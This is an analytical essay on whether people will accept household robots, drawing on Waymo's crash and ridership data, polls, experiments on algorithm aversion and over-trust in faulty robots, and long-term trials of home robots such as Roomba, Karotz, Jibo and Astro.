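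Waymo's cars still get help from people. In the third quarter, its remote staff assisted stopped cars in California 161,824 times, which is about four times per 100 rides, or once every 200 miles or so. The service became useful to customers while the cars still needed human help, and Sunday's laundry robot has likewise become useful with the help of remote operators.

Waymo's service has not clearly become profitable either. Alphabet, Google's parent company, combines Waymo's results with those of several smaller businesses in its reports. The group lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October. Few household robot companies could expect investors and lenders to provide that much after 17 years without a clear profit.

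### The crash comparison with human drivers

The newest published comparison covers Waymo's 271 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 crashes, which implies about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025.

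Waymo compares the crash reports it must file with the federal government with a human crash rate, based on police records and estimates of how far people drive in the same counties. It weights the human rate towards the districts where its taxis drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. For injury crashes, it also allows for an estimated 32% that people never report to the police. The crash count includes every collision in which someone was hurt, whoever was at fault.

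Waymo's data through March 2026 show that its cars had 13 injury crashes at intersections, compared with about 340 expected for human drivers. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, from an expected 139 to 73, and these made up nearly half of all injury crashes involving Waymo's cars.

The comparison has several weaknesses:

- Waymo designs it and publishes it, though it uses public crash reports and peer-reviewed methods.
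- The three serious crashes are a small count, and Waymo leaves out cases for which it has not yet obtained a police report. Chance alone could make the true average as high as about nine, which would still be about 85% below the 58 expected of human drivers.
- The average human driver includes drunk and exhausted people and those in old cars. No public data allow a comparison with sober, alert taxi drivers.
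- Many of Waymo's miles are empty (41% in California in the second quarter of 2026), and an empty car has no occupants to injure. But crashes in which an airbag inflated, which depend much less on who is inside, also fell by 82% through March.

An independent study supports the main result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million miles. Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of these crashes, or 1.28 per million miles compared with 4.06 for people, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

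IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The difference is probably partly because IIHS included crashes that only damaged property. Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate for where in the city its taxis drive.

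The researchers had to judge from each report whether a person would have called the police, so another team might have counted somewhat differently. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company volunteers its driverless mileage. They identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise but did not know how many driverless miles its cars had traveled. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

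Crash counts that ignore mileage can make a growing fleet look more dangerous. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet expanded, but that crashes per mile fell and most crashes were minor. A household robot company would face similar headlines after selling its first 10,000 machines.

### Afraid in polls, but willing to ride

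The American motoring organisation AAA has surveyed drivers about self-driving cars repeatedly since 2016. The share who said they would be afraid to ride in one has risen and fallen without a clear trend.

| AAA poll | Afraid to ride | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | Companies were testing with staff at the wheel |
| Late 2017 | 63% | Waymo had begun tests with an empty driver's seat |
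| Spring 2018 | 73% | Uber's car had killed Elaine Herzberg weeks earlier |
| 2019 | 71% | Waymo had begun selling rides, mostly with staff on board |
| 2021 | 54% | Waymo had opened its driverless service near Phoenix |
| 2023 | 68% | Driverless taxis were carrying passengers in San Francisco |
| 2024 | 66% | Cruise had lost its permits |
| 2025 | 61% | Waymo's weekly rides had grown more than tenfold in under two years |

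The Tempe crash probably contributed to the ten-point rise in fear in 2018. But no similar rise followed the Cruise accident, and fear had already jumped from 55% to 68% between 2022 and 2023, before that accident. The polls therefore don't show a simple relationship between a single accident and national opinion.

Polls about trust in driverless cars predict their use poorly. Only 13% of drivers told AAA in 2025 that they would trust a self-driving car, yet Waymo gave 15 million rides that year. A taxi company does not need most people's trust, because if 13% of adults in a large city are willing to ride, it has hundreds of thousands of potential customers. Most poll respondents also live far from any driverless taxi and are answering about an imaginary ride.

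Public opinion of driverless cars seems to improve where people can see them. GrowSF, a San Francisco political group that supports the cars, found that 67% of the city's voters favored driverless taxis in 2025, up from 44% in 2023. By then many of those voters had ridden in one or driven alongside one. The group has a clear interest in the result, and San Francisco is not a typical American city, but the change is large for two years.

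Evidence about riders is more limited because people who fear the cars don't take them. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of people had ridden in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa before it opened the service to everyone there in October. This shows that people on waiting lists can become customers, but not that riding makes people less afraid, since the most nervous had probably never signed up. A fair test would be to offer free rides to a random sample of people and then compare their opinions with those of similar people who weren't offered any.

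### Did fear delay the automatic elevator?

Corso's example of elevator operators would be a second case in which public acceptance came later than technical ability. The evidence for it is weak, since Corso cites no surveys, accidents or sales figures.

The dates also allow a technical explanation. Manufacturers sold push-button elevators from about the 1890s, but these generally answered one call at a time, which suited a small apartment building. A busy office tower needed a system that could coordinate several elevators as hundreds of people arrived at once. Such systems became available only around 1950, and many owners replaced their operators over the next two decades. For office towers, most of the apparent half-century delay was therefore technical.

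The expense of refitting a tower also delayed driverless elevators, and a building that had just bought manual ones had little reason to replace them. In 1945 a strike by New York's elevator operators forced office workers to climb the stairs, which gave landlords a strong motive to automate.

Popular histories describe passengers who walked out of an elevator when they found no operator inside, and manufacturers advertised emergency telephones and stop buttons to reassure the public. This is reasonable evidence that some people were nervous. To establish that their nervousness determined when automatic elevators replaced operators, a historian would need to show that buildings with suitable automatic elevators commonly kept operators because tenants demanded them.

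### What is different about a home

The regulatory delays that driverless cars faced are a poor guide to household robots. A company needs the state's permission to run taxis on California's roads, but people can usually buy a robot for their own kitchen without anyone's permission. New York's legislature could keep Waymo's cars out by leaving an old law unchanged, but it would have to pass a new one to keep a laundry robot out of an apartment.

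Regulators also have less control over a product once it is sold. California stopped Cruise's driverless taxis by suspending that one company's permits. If 10,000 families owned a faulty robot, officials could press the manufacturer to recall it, but some owners would probably keep using it. The manufacturer might be able to switch the robots off remotely, so its honesty about accidents would matter even more than Cruise's did.

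Household robots also differ from driverless cars in that they mostly endanger the people who live with them, at least one of whom chose to buy the robot. Elaine Herzberg had not agreed to share the road with Uber's test car. Strangers therefore have less reason to campaign against household robots. But the robots can still harm people who did not choose them, such as children, guests, paid carers, or a downstairs neighbor if a robot leaves a tap running.

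However, fear could matter more in a home. Waymo can fill its cars with the minority of a city's residents who are willing to ride. A family usually has to agree about a machine that goes into every bedroom, so one frightened grandparent may be enough to prevent the purchase. If 13% of adults were willing and couples formed at random, both partners would be willing in fewer than 2% of couples. Real couples tend to share opinions, so the true figure would be higher, but still below 13%.

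Waymo also chooses where its cars go. It maps an area, tests its cars there and refuses trips outside the boundary. A robot company could likewise sell only to homes that its machines can handle, much as Sunday chose the homes for its laundry trial. The company would have to turn away buyers with steep stairs or cluttered floors, and it would discover some difficulties only once the robot was inside.

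## How people respond to robots and their errors

Families will see their household robots make mistakes, and the data flywheel continues only if they keep the robots anyway. The simple model of the flywheel assumed that people have a fixed tolerance for errors, but experiments suggest that this tolerance varies a great deal. People have given up on a good algorithm because of modest errors, but they have also followed a robot right after watching it get lost.

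### Giving up on a good algorithm

The best-known experiments on this question, which did not involve robots, are in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). They tested whether people stop relying on an algorithm once they see it make mistakes. In the first of five studies, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They read real applicants' test scores, work experience and other details, and predicted how well each applicant had gone on to do. The researchers paid $1 for each accurate prediction in a final round of ten. Before that round, participants chose whether their own predictions or a statistical model's would count.

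The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Before choosing whether to bet on the model's predictions or their own, one group saw how the model did on 15 other applicants, another saw how they did themselves, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, although it would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions. Seeing their own larger errors did not make people significantly less likely to bet on themselves.

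The same thing happened when people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, though their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is strong evidence that seeing the model perform made them less likely to choose it.

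The Roomba owner who got rid of her robot after one ruined carpet fits this pattern. But the participants had to make their own predictions either way, so choosing the model saved them no work. A robot that folds one shirt in a hundred badly still folds the other 99, so its owner has a much better reason to put up with it.

The size of the errors matters too. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* describes experiments in which people's aversion to an algorithm disappeared as the errors they saw it make became smaller. The business-school model was off by about 23 points on a 100-point scale. Sunday's laundry robot folds about 99% of garments successfully, so its owner has much less to forgive.

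People were also more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger's predictions rather than their own. This is weak evidence because it compares separate experiments. If the pattern holds for housework, a family that already pays a cleaner may accept a robot more easily than someone who takes pride in their own cooking.

### Letting people adjust the result

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) then looked for a way to reduce the aversion in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. They asked 288 people to predict high school students' scores on a mathematics test, and told them that an available statistical model missed by 17.5 points out of 100 on average. Only 32% chose to use the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with 76% when they could change each prediction by up to 10 points.

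In a second experiment, with 816 people, the researchers varied how far people could adjust the model's predictions. When no adjustment was allowed, 47% chose the model. The share rose to 71% when people could move each prediction by 10 points, 71% with 5 points and 68% with only 2. Two points make little difference to a prediction that is typically wrong by 17.5, so people seem to want some control without caring much how far it extends. Those who could adjust the predictions also earned more, because more of them used the model.

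A third experiment, with 818 people, tested whether this lasts once people have experienced the errors. Those who could adjust the algorithm's predictions in the first round were more satisfied and more likely to choose it again after they learned how it had performed. In a further experiment, people also preferred another person's predictions when they could modify them, so the wish for control is not only a reaction to machines.

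A robot company could offer this kind of control cheaply by letting owners choose how the robot folds shirts or which rooms it enters. The finding also lends some support to Levine's argument. He values recoverable mistakes because robots can learn from them, but people may also forgive mistakes more easily when they can correct them. However, participants in these experiments changed predictions before the result counted and never corrected a robot, whereas a robot's owner usually finds a badly folded shirt afterwards.

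Dietvorst and colleagues noted that people who adjust an algorithm's forecasts often make them worse. Similarly, an owner who could raise a robot's speed limit, or let it carry boiling water, might like the robot more but be less safe with it.

The type of task may also limit what control can achieve. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists control among the main remedies, but notes that people resist algorithms more when a task seems subjective or emotional. Looking after a grandparent is both, unlike folding towels, and it is one of the jobs for which a general-purpose robot would be most valuable.

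### Obeying a faulty robot

People can also rely on a robot far too much. For *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Salem, Lakatos and colleagues invited 40 people, one at a time, to a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. Each was supposedly visiting a friend for lunch, but the friend was out, so the friend's robot received them. The robot worked properly for some guests, but for others it carried out the wrong command or drove in the wrong direction.

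The robot then made four strange requests. It asked the guest to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop, and log in with a password it supplied. Guests who had met the faulty robot rated it less trustworthy but were no less willing to do what it asked. Their willingness depended more on whether the effects of a request could be undone than on whether the robot had been working properly.

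In *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), the same researchers analyzed the guests' explanations for what they did. Of the 40 guests, 26 described simply following instructions, and six expressed regret. Eight mentioned that they were in an experiment. This is a serious weakness, because a real guest might have left the letters alone. The researchers also noted that an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve a test with real danger. With only 40 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference between the two groups.

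Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a fire drill whose purpose was kept secret from its 42 volunteers, mostly college students. Researchers asked them to follow a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, and for some volunteers it went into the wrong room first and drove in circles. The team then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked door they had come in through.

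All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it lose its way. With only 13 people in that half, the result is still consistent with a true refusal rate of about one in five. In smaller follow-up tests, volunteers questioned the robot only if it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself, and some still obeyed when it sent them towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Wagner, who had worked on the original drill, reported in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024) that people in this kind of research tend to rely on robots when they should not.

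These results are consistent with the forecasting experiments because the choices were different. In those experiments, people chose calmly between two options that took the same effort. In the fire drill, ignoring the robot meant working out another route through smoke, and in the Hertfordshire house it meant refusing a request in someone else's home. People seem more likely to abandon a machine when doing so takes little effort.

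The same person could distrust robots when deciding whether to buy one, then trust one too much after living with it. Someone who told a pollster that robots are unsafe might leave one alone with a hot iron after it had done the laundry without problems for a month. Acceptance could therefore exceed technical ability in homes that already have a robot, even if it lags behind ability everywhere else. The resulting accidents could then discourage other families from buying one.

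### How much safer than a person

Insurers and regulators may want a robot to be as safe as a person, but the public may want it to be safer. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found that people require a driverless car to be safer than a human driver. They also found that people overestimate how safely they drive, and that those who rate their own driving most highly demand the most safety from the machine.

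Suppose an average driver believes that she has half as many crashes as the average driver. A car that is 30% safer than average would be an improvement for her, but she would think it less safe than her own driving. She would accept only a car that was at least twice as safe as the average driver.

If people have the same bias at home, it could cause the delay described in the weak form of the claim. Suppose robots break plates as often as people do, but people think they themselves break half as many as they really do. Robots would then have to halve their errors again to seem as careful as people. In the simple model, that would take a little over three years if their total experience doubled every year. At the much faster learning rate from the phone-packing experiment, it would take less than a year.

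Overconfidence cannot fully explain people's fear. The insurance institute IIHS counted 68% fewer crashes for Waymo's cars than for human drivers. That reduction is large enough to satisfy the woman in the example, but most Americans still say they are afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Many may not know Waymo's safety record, or may dislike giving up the steering wheel no matter how safe the car is.

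### Whether an apology helps

Robot makers can also try to repair trust after a mistake. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics and Trust Repair*, asked 30 students at Virginia Tech to build a small wall from foam bricks with the help of a four-legged robot that had an arm. The robot fetched bricks in one task and counted those left in storage in the other. The researchers scripted its successes and failures. Its screen showed a happy face after a success and a sad face after a failure, when the robot also apologized and asked for a second chance.

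At each stage, the students answered a 14-item questionnaire that gave a trust score from 0 to 100. Their average score before working with the robot was 65.3.

| Stage | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After a success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After a failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a short pause | 65.2 | 61.0 |

After the apology, the robot regained 44% of the lost trust in the first task and 38% in the second. Ratings of how friendly and communicative it was returned to the high 70s in the fetching task, while ratings of its competence rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s.

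The study can't show how much of this recovery the apology caused, since every student received one. Some trust might have returned anyway as the annoyance wore off. Among the five students who started with the most negative attitudes to robots, trust fell further after the apology in the first task, though five people are too few to support a conclusion.

The scores also give a rough idea of how reliable a robot must be to keep people's trust. A success raised trust by about 10 points and a failure lowered it by about 20, so without apologies a robot would need to succeed about two times in three to keep trust from falling. If every apology restored 8 points, it would need to succeed a little over half the time. Figure's humanoids, with a 56% success rate in unfamiliar homes, would barely manage that. This second estimate is too low, because an apology that a family hears every other day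 will soon stop working.

Salem and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that a build-up of small errors may damage trust for longer than one large error. If that applies to household robots, letting them learn through frequent minor mistakes could do lasting damage to their owners' trust. But the same paper also describes an experiment in which a humanoid seemed more human and more likable when it occasionally made the wrong gesture. However, a wrong gesture makes no extra work for the onlooker, whereas an owner has to spend a minute refolding a badly folded shirt.

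In a simulated evacuation, explanations made people more likely to follow a guide robot, even when the explanations contained no useful information. A company could therefore regain trust with a well-worded explanation without fixing the fault.

### What surveys ask

Experiments can show what causes people to rely on a machine, but they usually involve small groups and an hour or two of contact. Surveys reach more kinds of people and cover situations that researchers could not stage, though most respondents have to imagine the robot.

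*Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 200 American adults online in April 2026. Nearly three quarters had never used a robot. Respondents considered four services, two in the home and two in a hospital. One home service noticed when someone was overwhelmed with work and suggested a break, and the other raised the alarm when an elderly parent fell. Respondents considered each service as a chatbot, a robot that acts by itself, and a robot that a person controls remotely, and were told to assume that each would perform at least as well as an average human.

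People rated whether they would seek out each version for themselves, whether they would avoid it, and whether they would be glad it existed for others who wanted it. The researchers put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Willingness to seek out a service ranged from 0.43 for the remotely controlled robot that suggested breaks to 0.71 for the chatbot that reported falls.

In all 12 cases, people were happier for others to have the service than to use it themselves, by 0.20 on average. Some of this gap comes from a lack of need, since someone with healthy parents has no use for a fall alarm. Still, a company that estimated demand from general approval would expect too many customers. For regulators, the gap suggests that people who don't want a robot would not stop their neighbors from having one.

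Mathur and colleagues recruited their 200 participants from an online panel and do not use them to estimate national opinion. In 2017, the Pew Research Center asked a national sample of 4,135 American adults about a robot caregiver for themselves or a relative, and about 41% were interested while 59% were not. Pew's sample is far better for estimating national opinion, but the answers reflect a much older picture of robots, and Pew asked about care, which people may be more reluctant to hand over than laundry.

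### Injury, privacy, price and usefulness

Privacy is the worry that surveys have measured best. Mathur and colleagues asked which recordings people would let a home robot make and store. If the robot acted by itself and kept the data in the home, 76.5% would let it record speech while they interacted with it. Only 6% would let it record video continuously and send it to remote computers, and only 4.5% would if a person controlled the robot. No form of continuous recording was acceptable to more than 23%.

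Respondents preferred the autonomous robot to the remotely controlled one in every matched comparison. This is awkward for companies such as 1X and Sunday, which rely on remote staff. A robot that tidies while everyone is out also needs its cameras on all the time, although the survey did not ask about video that the robot deletes immediately after use.

The loss of privacy to a remote operator is one of the things people object to most, but a more capable robot would not need an operator. Part of what looks like a problem of acceptance may therefore disappear as the robots improve.

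In a survey of 200 people about socially intelligent machines, only four mentioned discomfort with physical robots or a physical malfunction when asked an open question about risks. Of the respondents, 16.5% mentioned data privacy, 16.5% feared a loss of human connection, 14% thought people would rely on the machines too much, and 36.5% had no concerns. But none of the services in the survey involved lifting or carrying anything, and people might worry far more about a robot carrying a kettle.

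Usefulness was among the strongest predictors of whether people intended to use Astro, a small wheeled robot from Amazon that patrols the home and has a screen for a face. In *Astro, I'm Home!* (Fischer, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), 198 people watched a video of just under three minutes in which Astro moved around a home, interacted with the people in it, kept watch and caused its users difficulties. They then rated the robot and said whether they intended to use it.

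The ratings that most consistently predicted this intention were how useful people expected the robot to be, how enjoyable it seemed, how easy it looked to use, how much they trusted it, and whether people who mattered to them would approve. How warm it seemed made almost no difference. The best combination of ratings explained about 55% of the differences in intention among roughly 60 people whose answers the researchers had held back to test it.

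Price had only about a quarter of the weight of ease of use, probably because nobody had to pay. It may matter more in a real purchase. The visitor in Wuzhen, for example, liked the massage robot but was put off by its price. The study also can't show that making a robot more useful would make people want it more, because those who enjoyed the video may have rated everything highly. Astro has no arms, so people were judging a companion that patrols, which is a much weaker test of usefulness than a machine that does the dishes.

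### When the owner is not the only person affected

The importance of other people's approval in the Astro study suggests that a household's acceptance of a robot depends on more than one person. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on robots and sensors for older people in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, and found that those involved often want different things. Clinicians may want detailed records of a resident's movements even if the resident wants strict limits on recording. Staff may value automation that saves them time, while families may care more about human contact.

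Someone other than the person who benefits often has to keep the robot running. In private homes, relatives and informal carers usually set up the equipment and fix it when it fails, often with little technical knowledge and no support on site. In care homes, staff may switch off a system that interrupts them with too many alerts, even if it works as intended. The review therefore recommends measuring false alarms per day and recovery time after a fault, as well as accuracy.

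The paper is technical and doesn't estimate how often such disagreements stop a family from using a robot, but its examples show why a survey of individuals can mislead. Mathur and colleagues asked people whether they would be glad for others to have a service, and most said they would. They did not ask how people would feel if the other person was their husband or flatmate and the robot would be in their own bedroom.

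Robots' errors also affect visitors. The people in Hertfordshire who poured juice into a plant at a robot's suggestion were guests of its supposed owner and had no experience of how it behaved. An owner may learn which of a robot's suggestions to ignore, but a babysitter on her first evening will not know.

### From saying yes to buying

Stated intentions are a limited guide to what people will do. The psychologist Paschal Sheeran combined the results of 422 studies in 2002 and found that intentions explained about 28% of the differences in people's later behavior. In the Astro result, ratings explained 55% of the differences in intention. If ratings affect behavior only through intention, a rough estimate is that they would explain 0.55 × 0.28, or about 15%, of the differences in who ends up using the robot.

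The figure for a $20,000 robot could be higher or lower. People think more about an expensive purchase, which should make them more likely to do what they intend, but this also leaves more time for a partner to object or for the money to be spent on something else. In the personal-computer study that Young and colleagues cited, fewer than half of would-be buyers followed through, and they were considering a familiar product with a known price. Most people have never used a household robot, so their intentions are probably less settled.

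Polls about fear underestimate how many people will use a technology, as Waymo's ridership showed. Pollsters could make the same public look eager for household robots by asking whether people would welcome help with the laundry, or hostile by asking whether they would trust a machine near their children.

A better study would ask people to spend their own money. A company could offer the same robot to randomly chosen households at different prices, with and without remote operators, then count how many paid a deposit and how many still had the robot after a year. Comparing the offers with and without operators would show how much the operators deter buyers, which a questionnaire can't measure.

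### Whether acceptance follows from usefulness

Most of the evidence suggests that improving a machine does change how people feel about it, contrary to the strong form of the claim. Aversion to algorithms faded as their errors shrank, and expected usefulness was one of the best predictors of wanting an Astro. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), summarizing earlier research, reports that people's willingness to rely on an algorithm depends more on how effective they think it is than on any unease about using it.

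People do not always accept a machine that performs better than a person, as the airline-passenger task showed. They seem to respond to the size of the errors they see it make, so acceptance can come some time after a robot has overtaken the average human. This fits the weak form of the claim, and the delay shrinks if errors fall fast or owners get some control.

People would still have some objections to household robots even if the robots worked very well. Mathur and colleagues told survey respondents to assume competent performance, and respondents still preferred robots without a remote operator and recordings that stayed in the home. Engineers can address some of these objections by changing the design, for instance by processing video inside the robot, and others will fade as remote help becomes unnecessary.

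The hardest objections to overcome come from people who gain nothing from the robot. A parent who no longer has to fold laundry may decide that the robot's cameras are worth it. A lodger who does his own washing has to live with the same cameras but gets no help from the robot, so improving its folding gives him no more reason to accept it.

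## What happened when robots were put in homes

Researchers and companies have been putting robots into ordinary homes for more than twenty years, and the results show whether families keep using them, which questionnaires can't. People usually kept robots that did some housework, even clumsily, and soon lost interest in robots that mostly talked. Those who stopped using a robot seldom gave distrust as the reason.

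### Vacuums that needed looking after

iRobot, the company Brooks co-founded, began selling the Roomba in 2002 for about $200 and had sold a million by late 2004. By 2024, all makers together were shipping about 20.6 million robot vacuums a year, according to the market research company IDC. An unhappy buyer of an early Roomba lost little money, but the robot was very limited. It could not map a house, and it got stuck on wires and rug fringes.

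For *Domestic Robot Ecology* (2010), Sung, Grinter and Christensen gave Roombas to 30 households around Atlanta that had never owned a robotic appliance. They followed each household for six months, making 149 home visits in all, to study how people came to live with the robots. Before the robots arrived, participants drew plans of their homes and marked where they would use the robots, and everyone marked the entire indoor area. They vacuumed once a week on average but planned to have the robot do it every day with hardly any help.

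The robots soon broke a full-length mirror, swallowed toys and damaged furniture. Owners forgave these accidents for the first month or so because they thought the robot was still learning its surroundings. It was learning very little, and the owners did most of the adapting. They put a book under a lamp so that the robot would not get stuck climbing its base, folded up rugs before each run, and cut off a rug's tassels.

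By the sixth month, owners expected less of the robot. One family had marked all three floors of its house but ran the robot only in the busiest areas, such as the living room and kitchen. Owners typically cleaned one room at a time and cleared away wires first. Some kept the robot's cleaning brush beside their house keys as a reminder to maintain it.

Sung and colleagues describe two households that stopped using their robots because of the robots' technical limits. One man had said beforehand that he would rather not use a robot if he had to tidy the floor for it, and he stopped after a few runs for that reason. The other household liked how well the robot cleaned but abandoned it after five months because it kept breaking down.

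The study supports Levine's view that people will tolerate a household robot's mistakes while it learns, since the families forgave accidents worse than a badly folded shirt, such as a broken mirror. But the Atlanta families had unusual reasons to be patient. The robot was free, about half the households earned more than $100,000 a year, and many participants had a technical background. They also forgave accidents partly because they believed the robot would improve. A company can't count on the same forgiveness if its robot keeps making the same mistake in the third month.

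Affection also helped. Thirteen households named their Roomba within two weeks, and people who still treated it as a social being at the end of the study were likely to put more effort into maintaining it. An earlier study, *My Roomba Is Rambo* (Sung, Guo and colleagues, 2007), found that people who grew fond of their robot enjoyed cleaning more. Usefulness still mattered most in *"Cute Companion" or "Awful Thing"*, a survey that asked people to rate five robots as alternatives to pets. Respondents preferred the Roomba mainly because it cleans, though many thought it poor company.

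Households' willingness to adapt may also help general-purpose robots. Epoch worried about whether a robot's skills would transfer to a rearranged room, but a family that clears the floor for a vacuum might also keep its mugs on one shelf for a robot that unloads the dishwasher. However, each new chore would probably need its own adjustments, and the man who refused to pick up wires would not make that many changes.

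The vacuums also changed who did the cleaning. In three of the Atlanta households, children aged 9 to 12 became the main users. They emptied the dust bin and changed the filters, and knew how to do this better than their parents did. A company that plans for adult owners should expect a ten-year-old to give its robot instructions within a month, which is harmless with a vacuum but could be dangerous with a robot that can use a stove.

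### A talking rabbit, six months on

De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk put 70 robots into people's homes for six months and asked why some people refused or abandoned them (*Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, 2017). The robot, Karotz, was a 30-centimeter plastic rabbit with movable ears. It did no physical work, but it read out the news and weather, played the radio, gave reminders and made random remarks.

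The team also repeatedly interviewed 21 of the users, as de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2017) describe in *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology*.

| Time since the robot arrived | People interviewed | Lost since the previous interview |
|---|---|---|
| Day of arrival | 21 | – |
| 2 weeks | 18 | 3 |
| 1 month | 17 | 1 |
| 2 months | 13 | 4 |
| 6 months | 7 | 6 |

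Two-thirds of the participants had left the study by the end, although those who finished could keep the robot. Some may have dropped out because they were tired of interviews, but de Graaf and colleagues say that people who rejected the robot left the study. Ten of the 14 departures came after the first month, so a trial of a few weeks would have missed most of them.

The researchers concluded that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use to win people over at first, and has to be useful for them to keep it. Karotz could do little that a phone couldn't. By the sixth month some users knew all its programs, and a student who had kept it that long said that "at a certain point it becomes boring."

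The seven people who stayed mostly said they would miss the robot, and they valued its company more than its usefulness. This seems to contradict the researchers' conclusion. The most likely explanation is that those who wanted a useful machine had already left.

The same sorting could mislead a company that surveys its customers. *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk, 2016) reported that ratings of the 70 robots fell at first and later rose, and suggested that people had warmed to the robot through familiarity. Ratings could also rise because owners who disliked the robot dropped out. If 7 of 21 owners rate a robot 6 out of 7 and the other 14 rate it 3, the average is 4. If the 14 leave, the average rises to 6 without anyone changing their rating.

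Other studies found similar declines. *Robots in Family Routines* (2024) summarizes earlier research in which people used home robots less after a few weeks and often stopped completely within six months, disappointed by what the robots could do. Families can also outgrow a robot. *The robot that stayed*, which revisited families four years after they had hosted a robot reading companion, notes that a tutor that suits a four-year-old may seem babyish to an eight-year-old.

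At six months, 29 of the 30 Atlanta households with robot vacuums were still in their study, compared with 7 of the 21 people who had a Karotz. Staying in a study isn't the same as using a robot, and the two groups lived in different countries. But neither group paid for its robot, so price can't explain the difference. Privacy probably can't either, because everyone in both groups had agreed to have the robot at home. The vacuum picked up dirt every time it ran, which made it worth some trouble.

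### Why Jibo failed, and why Astro is harder to judge

Jibo was a talking tabletop robot with a swiveling body, designed by a company founded by the MIT roboticist Cynthia Breazeal. The company raised more than $3.5 million from the public in 2014 and nearly $73 million in total. According to The Robot Report, deliveries slipped until September 2017, and the company canceled orders from 45 countries because the robot would not work well enough there. When Jibo went on general sale for $899, it competed with Amazon's Echo, a speaker that cost about a quarter as much and could do more.

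Owners who commented on the article mostly complained that Jibo did too little. One had bought it because it looked fun, found that it couldn't even keep a shopping list, and called it a $1,000 paperweight. Others loved it, including a woman whose 70-year-old husband talked to it all day. Those owners lost it too. In 2019 the robots played a recorded farewell saying that the servers they relied on would soon shut down, as Gizmodo reported in *Failed Robot Toy Jibo Tells Users Goodbye*. Buyers of a $20,000 robot that depends on its maker's software and staff face the same risk, with much more money at stake.

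Jibo's price clearly hurt it, but a lower price might not have saved it. IEEE Spectrum's *Anki, Jibo, and Kuri*, a guest article by a roboticist whose own social-robot company had closed, points out that Anki sold a small robot for $250, had raised over $180 million, and still shut down. The writer thinks all these companies struggled to give people a reason to keep using their products after the novelty wore off. Bartneck (2021), in *Why Do All Social Robots Fail In The Market*, names failed attempts by the large firms NEC, Mitsubishi and Bosch, and counts Sony's robot dog Aibo as probably the only exception.

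Lack of use is therefore the best explanation for Jibo's failure, and price made it worse. Owners said little about distrust in their complaints, but people who distrusted a robot with a camera on the kitchen counter would not have bought one, so the complaints can't show how many customers the company lost to distrust.

Amazon's Astro is harder to judge because Amazon did not publish sales figures. The company started selling the wheeled robot by invitation in 2021, for about $1,000 at first and later about $1,600. Documents leaked to the technology site Motherboard that year suggested that some people who had worked on Astro thought it was not ready and might fall down stairs, which Amazon disputed. In late 2023 Amazon launched a version that patrolled businesses, but withdrew it within a year, refunded the buyers and said it would concentrate on the home version.

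Astro had no arms, so it could do little that a few cheap fixed cameras couldn't. This suggests that few homes had one because it wasn't useful enough, which also fits the survey of people who watched Astro on video. Distrust may have contributed, since critics objected to an Amazon camera that followed people around their homes. But Amazon chose who could buy the robot, so its small presence in homes doesn't show that the public rejected it.

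### NEO, sold but apparently not delivered

1X's humanoid, NEO, should test whether people will live with a robot that has arms. Customers can buy it for $20,000 or rent it for at least six months at $499 a month, as Merritt (2026) reported in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*. Buying it costs about as much as renting it for 40 months.

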